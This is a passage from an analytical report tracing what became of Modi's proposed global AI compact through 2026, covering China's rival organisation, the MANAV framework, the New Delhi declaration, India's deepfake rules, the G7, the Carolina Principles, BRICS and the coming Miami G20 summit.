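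By November 2026 the organisation had 38 founding members but was not yet fully operational. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), making China the first member to do so (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). EconoTimes adds that China wants the organisation to focus on practical partnerships and building capacity in the Global South.

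China began with an institution that has a headquarters, members and a founding agreement, and left most of the rules for later. Modi proposed principles that included prohibitions and were more specific than the broad aims Xinhua reports for China's institution, but he had no institution of his own and no agreement for supportive governments to sign.

India did not join. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) argues that this puts the country in a precarious position, because many other BRICS members have joined and India could lose influence over international AI norms. It suggests that India may have stayed out because of security concerns and its alignments with other powers. Those reasons are understandable, since China hosts the body and Pakistan helped to found it. Many other countries, including the United States, have not joined either. Staying out hurts India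 more among developing countries. Modi had asked for technology that is "global" and not merely "national", and some of the governments he was appealing to now have a place to discuss AI without India.

### The partnership with Australia and Canada

India's most concrete result on AI in Johannesburg came from meetings on the sidelines between Modi and the prime ministers of Australia, Anthony Albanese, and Canada, Mark Carney. The three governments announced the Australia-Canada-India Technology and Innovation Partnership. StratNews Global reports that it will concentrate on green energy and on resilient supply chains, including those for critical minerals. The three countries will also explore how to develop AI and spread its use to improve public services and quality of life. Their officials were to meet in the first quarter of 2026.

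The three governments announced the partnership on 22 November, before Modi's speech on AI, so it was not a response to the compact. Its AI component also has a different purpose, which is to get more people to use the technology, and the announced aims do not include oversight, audits or prohibited uses. Unlike the compact, the partnership had named members and a date for the next step.

Canada also expressed support for India's AI Impact Summit. This was useful to Modi, who had just invited every G20 country to New Delhi and needed governments to come, but it did not commit Canada to any particular outcome or to a position on the compact.

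### Press and expert reaction

Most of the published reaction was Indian. Much of it was news reporting, like the IANS story, that repeated the government's press summary, PMINDIA's *PM addresses G20 session* (2025), without adding independent judgment.

The same wording also appeared abroad. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20* quotes Modi as saying that "the ultimate decision should be made by humans", which comes from the press summary, not the speech. It also reports him warning that AI is advancing faster than the world's ability to regulate it. The official text from PMINDIA contains no such warning; his complaint there is about concentration and competition. Reports like these are evidence that the proposal reached readers outside India, but not that anyone had assessed it.

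Business Standard, an Indian financial newspaper, supported Modi's call in an editorial on 26 November and argued that the world needs "operational standards", meaning rules specific enough to apply. The newspaper's own summary lists what a meaningful compact would require: shared safety norms, independent audits, access to open-source models and affordable computing.

The demand for independent audits goes further than Modi's speech. He wanted important AI systems to be auditable, but a company could meet that requirement by keeping good records that nobody examines. An independent audit requires someone outside the company to examine them. It also raises the questions of who appoints and pays the auditor, which India's guidelines from earlier that month left open.

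The editorial also addressed a problem that Modi's principles did not cover. More than 100 countries, mostly in the Global South, are outside the major initiatives on AI governance, and the existing rules overlap or conflict. The newspaper feared a regulatory race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to compete for business. A compact among the G20 alone would not prevent this, because companies could move to countries that had not joined. The editorial therefore made cheaper computing and open models part of the bargain, to give poorer countries a reason to join. Modi had presented access as part of India's own approach to AI, not as one of the compact's principles.

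In this respect the newspaper was closer to Mohanty, whose essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had combined access with common standards, such as a single definition of "foundation models". Mohanty also wanted principles such as fairness and accountability to apply whatever a country's political and social values. Applying such principles everywhere is much more ambitious, because governments that share a technical definition can still disagree about what counts as fair.

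The editorial's argument about the volume of AI-generated content is weaker. It cites warnings that nearly 90% of online content might be AI-generated by 2026 as evidence of a vast increase in the risk of misinformation. But the figure is a forecast, and even an accurate count would include product descriptions, translations and other material that deceives nobody. The case for acting against deepfakes depends instead on how many people they mislead or harm.

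The Business Standard editorial argued that India could lead on a global strategy, provided the major powers accepted shared responsibilities, because it had many technology professionals and was about to host the AI Impact Summit. This is according to a summary by Vision IAS, an Indian company that prepares candidates for the civil service examinations. The condition was far from being met, since the United States was absent from Johannesburg and China was recruiting for its own organisation.

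In the Hindustan Times of 5 December, Mehta saw Modi's call as a "meaningful shift" towards tying technology to development and equity, and argued that well-designed AI could let poor countries leapfrog old constraints. Her first example was health care, where she cited a World Health Organization figure that roughly 4.5 billion people lacked full access to essential services in 2021. This is a reasonable argument for the access and training that Modi described as pillars of India's approach. It does not help much in judging the compact, because a diagnostic tool could reach every village and still be unsafe or impossible to audit. The shift was also less new than she suggests, because Modi had been talking about sharing AI's benefits since at least 2023.

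Sceptical commentators in India, including Malhotra and Sahdev, focused on the country's own capacity to govern AI. Sahdev argued that practical bottlenecks such as contaminated data sets and unmonitored "model drift", in which a system becomes less accurate as conditions change, can hurt a whole economy. Neither argued against a global compact, but their objections would make it harder for India to persuade others, because India is asking the G20 for auditable AI and can expect questions about how it audits AI at home.

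Foreign commentators seem to have paid the proposal little attention. AFP's *G20 Summit in South Africa* (2025), a guide to the summit's highlights, put critical minerals, debt relief and climate action in its headline. A long CBS News report on the declaration covered the American boycott, climate and debt without mentioning AI, but it was published before Modi's speech. The boycott was a bigger story than the proposal, and Modi had given specialists little to examine.

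## What happened to the proposal during 2026

India had its next chance to add detail to the compact three months after Johannesburg, when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. In his inaugural address on 19 February, Modi said that more than 100 countries were represented. He called for global standards on AI but did not mention a compact.

### The MANAV framework

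Modi presented a framework called MANAV instead. The word means "human" in Hindi, and he used its letters as an English acronym. He explained each part in a few words, in a mixture of Hindi and English, according to narendramodi.in's *PM Modi outlines the M.A.N.A.V. vision for AI* (2026):

- **Moral and Ethical Systems:** AI should be based on ethical guidelines.
- **Accountable Governance:** there should be transparent rules and robust oversight.
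- **National Sovereignty:** the rights over data belong to whoever the data belongs to.
- **Accessible and Inclusive:** AI should be a "multiplier", not a monopoly.
- **Valid and Legitimate:** AI should be lawful and verifiable.

PIB called this a roadmap, though Modi gave no steps or dates. It repeats parts of the compact. It names oversight, and "verifiable" is close to the compact's "auditable". Later in the speech, Modi said that trust must be built into the technology from the start, which is roughly what he had meant by safety by design. He also compared AI to satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the final decision to the driver. He was talking about the direction humanity takes AI, so the comparison doesn't establish who is responsible for a particular decision.

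National sovereignty was not among the compact's principles, and it is in tension with them. Joining a compact means accepting common rules, including some a government would not have chosen. A government that gives sovereignty the same weight as oversight can easily justify refusing those rules.

Modi's proposal changed most on deepfakes. He said that fabricated content was destabilising open societies and that digital content should carry authenticity labels, as food carries nutrition labels, so that people know what is real and what AI has made. He also wanted standards for watermarks and for identifying sources. He did not repeat his call for strict prohibitions or mention terrorism.

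He also made a stronger case for openness. He said that some countries and companies treat AI as a strategic asset to be developed in secret, whereas India believes that millions of young people can make it better and safer if developers share their code. Sharing code could plausibly help people find faults, but it works against his watermarks, because anyone who can edit an image generator's code can delete the part that adds the mark.

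### The New Delhi declaration

The summit's declaration did not go as far as the speech. It has seven headings, or "chakras", ranging from access to AI resources to energy efficiency. The full text, reproduced in Bhavsar (2026), *AI Impact Summit 2026*, has nothing on human oversight, transparency, audits, deepfakes or prohibited uses. The section on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks".

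Under each heading, the participants mention at least one new initiative that they describe as voluntary. They mostly "take note" of these initiatives, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges something without endorsing it. The most relevant to the compact is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. It could help a country without its own testing institute examine an AI system, but it doesn't oblige any developer to allow this.

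Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations initially endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the text as voluntary and non-binding.

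The organisers base their case for the declaration on that list of names. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) quotes a statement in which they called the declaration "a significant milestone" and evidence of a "broad-based global consensus" on using AI for growth and social good. They had some reason to be pleased, because the United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration at the previous summit in the series, in Paris a year earlier, and the United States had stayed away from Johannesburg.

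But the consensus is about using AI and includes very little about governing it. A government could endorse every line without changing a law, inspecting a model or forbidding anything, which probably helps to explain why so many did. As a step towards the compact, the declaration is weaker than the G20's Johannesburg declaration, which at least listed human oversight and transparency among the matters to address. Hosting the meeting gave India its best opportunity of the year to present Modi's principles to other governments, but the declaration does not include them.

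### India's rules on AI-made content

India turned one of Modi's principles into domestic law. MeitY published an amendment to its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February, and it took effect on 20 February, the day after his speech. It covers audio, images and video that AI or other software has made or altered and that people would probably mistake for a real person or event. Routine editing, such as correcting colours or compressing a file, is exempt.

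A service that lets people make such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent data that helps trace its origin. Large social networks must ask users to declare AI-made uploads, check those declarations with technical tools and display a label. When a court or the government orders a platform to remove unlawful content, the platform has three hours to comply, down from 36. A platform that breaks the rules risks losing its protection from liability for what its users post.

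Some content is forbidden even with a label. Services must take technical measures to stop people from making child sexual abuse material, intimate images of someone who has not consented, forged documents, and fakes that misrepresent a person or an event in order to deceive. India therefore bans deepfakes it considers harmful, such as a fabricated confession by an election candidate, and permits others with a label, such as a film scene that makes an actor look younger. This policy is closer to what Modi asked for in Johannesburg if his request is translated as "restrictions" rather than "prohibitions".

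These rules are India's most detailed account of what a compact might forbid, but they would be hard to apply in other countries. The duties fall on online services, so downloaded models and foreign sites remain as hard to reach as before. Three hours is also very little time to judge whether a video is a deception or a joke. A platform that could lose its legal protection will tend to delete the video before settling that question, and other democracies may not want to copy that.

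### Standards for AI at the G7

Modi came closest to reviving the compact on 17 June, at the G7 summit in Evian, France. India is not a G7 member, but he spoke as a guest in a session on the "safe, rapid and efficient rollout" of AI. He again did not use the word "compact". The official text, Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit* (2026), has four suggestions:

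- AI systems that are safe by design
- common standards, testing frameworks and regulatory sandboxes
- global cooperation against deepfakes, misinformation and cyber fraud
- a share of AI's benefits for every country in the Global South

Of the compact's principles, only safety by design kept nearly its original wording. For deepfakes, Modi recommended watermarks and tools that authenticate content, and again did not propose a ban. On human oversight, he cited Pope Leo XIV's recent message on AI, which had called for "meaningful human control", and said that MANAV expressed the same belief.

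He spent longer on children than on any of these. He said AI could teach children in their own languages, but without safeguards it could expose them to misinformation, deepfakes and exploitation. He had also said in New Delhi that AI should be "child-safe and family-guided", just as a school syllabus is curated. The Johannesburg speech did not mention child safety. Governments may find it easier to agree on this than on a general rule on deepfakes, since they can agree about the exploitation of children even if they disagree about political speech.

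Modi's most useful addition was to cite civil aviation and maritime transport as examples of how the world could write common rules that benefit every country. His 2023 proposal to the G20 had included no such examples for AI.

Aviation regulation offers answers to several questions Modi left open in Johannesburg. Under a 1944 treaty, governments set minimum standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. Each government certifies its own airlines and aircraft, and must tell the agency where its rules differ from the standards. The agency audits how well governments supervise safety, and countries generally recognise one another's certificates. An AI compact on this pattern would have a drafting body, national inspectors and a check on the inspectors. Developers would have an incentive to take part, because approval in one country would count in others.

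The comparison is weak in one respect, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas an aviation authority can ground an aircraft when it finds a fault. Testing before release would therefore matter more than it does in aviation, but Modi did not say whether his testing frameworks would be compulsory.

He also said that frontier models were becoming important in cybersecurity and that "democratic nations" should have access to them to protect their critical infrastructure. In the same passage he said that no country is secure in cyberspace unless all countries are, which, if true, is an argument for giving defensive tools to countries that are not democracies as well. Limiting access to democracies fits poorly with a global agreement, and in Johannesburg he had wanted technology to be global and not merely national. The request does make sense as a message to the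 G7, whose most powerful member is home to many of the companies that build these models.

### The Carolina Principles

The United States took over the G20 presidency after Johannesburg and used it to promote a different approach. Innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and on 2 September they agreed on the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The G20 has 21 members, including the European Union and the African Union, so he may have meant all of them except South Africa, which Washington has not invited to this year's leaders' summit. His count appears to include India in either case.

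The principles apply to emerging technologies in general and do not mention AI. Most of them concern research funding, testing and getting products to market. Ministers aim to regulate through each sector's existing rules where appropriate, and to write new ones only for "novel considerations" that existing law cannot handle. Under this approach, the medical regulator would deal with software that reads X-rays, and the banking regulator with software that approves loans. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, cited commercial drones as a technology that did need new rules, because nobody had written aviation law with large-scale drone delivery in mind.

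Some of Modi's principles fit this scheme better than others. Rules on deepfakes could count as filling a gap, so India's labelling law is probably compatible with it. A duty to make every important AI system auditable fits less well, because it would apply across sectors whether or not existing regulators had found a gap. The Carolina Principles do not require human oversight or prohibit any uses. Under them, governments should also weigh what is lost by delaying a technology or going without it, which Modi did not raise in Johannesburg.

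The larger difference is over who makes the rules. The ministers call on G20 members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty", while "allowing for engagement in international discussions". They want cooperation between countries to be voluntary. A government with this view could still join a compact, but it would have little reason to start one.

In a separate statement from the same meeting, the ministers of the G20 (2026) did support "secure and trustworthy" AI and acknowledged the group's earlier AI principles. They also affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. Competition helps people who choose a product, but it doesn't help someone whose face appears in a deepfake, because that person was never the model's customer.

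India gave up little by agreeing. Its own guidelines of November 2025 also rely on existing regulators, favour sandboxes and put innovation ahead of caution, so the Carolina Principles are closer to Indian domestic policy than to Modi's compact.

A G20 text on AI did use the word "compact", but for another purpose. The ministers mention an "AI Prosperity Compact", through which companies, universities and research institutions voluntarily support training objectives published by the G20 (2026). The objectives include apprenticeships, AI credentials and better access to computing for students. They overlap considerably with Modi's call for training on a very large scale, but not at all with his rules on safety and misuse.

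### BRICS and the United Nations

India had another chance as host when it chaired BRICS in 2026. The group's leaders adopted their New Delhi Declaration on 12 September, ten days after Chapel Hill. BRICS was a promising group for a compact in one respect, because its leaders had issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 calling for global AI governance with the United Nations at its centre.

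As BRICS chair, India seems to have concentrated on access to AI. When the BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May, they stressed international cooperation to make AI resources more widely available, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). Zhang (2026), in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, reports one sentence on AI from the leaders' declaration, about its "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. Zhang's article is a short news summary, so it is weak evidence of what else the leaders agreed. The declaration probably said more about AI, since Hindustan Times' *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026) counts AI among its main takeaways. Neither article on the declaration reports a compact.

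The leaders also reaffirmed the central role of the United Nations in the international system (El Ciudadano, *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)*, 2026). *BRICS Summit 2026* (Dash, 2026) reports that Modi warned the summit about the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals". The warning resembled the complaint about concentration and competition that had opened his Johannesburg speech. It concerned what powerful countries might withhold from others, whereas the compact was mainly about what criminals and careless developers might do.

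The United Nations already had a forum that could have discussed the compact. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, three months before Modi spoke in Johannesburg, and scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Every UN member can take part, which would address the concern raised in Business Standard about the 100 or more countries outside the main initiatives. However, the Assembly set up the forum to discuss and share experience, not to negotiate a treaty.

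At the General Assembly in September, India again put access first. S. Jaishankar, the external affairs minister, chaired a meeting of like-minded Global South countries on the sidelines and told them that AI must not create new divides, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). Modi likewise asks in all his speeches for AI's benefits to reach poorer countries, which is the part of his message that needs no new rules.

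### The Miami summit

Donald Trump is due to host the G20 leaders at his golf resort in Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December 2026. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), Global Governance Media's briefing book for the summit, has three themes: economic growth, affordable energy and technology. It describes the technology theme as "supporting super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone". The leaders are also expected to consider formally adopting the Carolina Principles, which would make it the G20's newest position on technology that each country should write its own rules.

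India's foreign ministry announced on 7 December that Modi plans to attend the G20 summit in Miami at Trump's invitation (Hindustan Times, *PM Modi to visit US for G20 Summit*, 2026). He will also visit the Czech Republic, Canada and Belgium on the same tour. Open Magazine's *PM Modi to Visit Four Nations* (2026) lists trade, investment, defence, energy and critical minerals among the subjects of the trip, but not AI. That list covers the whole tour, so he could still raise the compact at the summit.

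More than 20 leaders wrote articles for the briefing book. Modi's is titled "A force for global progress". Xi Jinping's is titled "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance", so a reader scanning the contents page for a leader with a plan for AI rules will find China's first. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, put AI in the title of his article about that year's agenda. India could bring the compact back to a G20 whose host wants to discuss AI, if it has a draft to offer.
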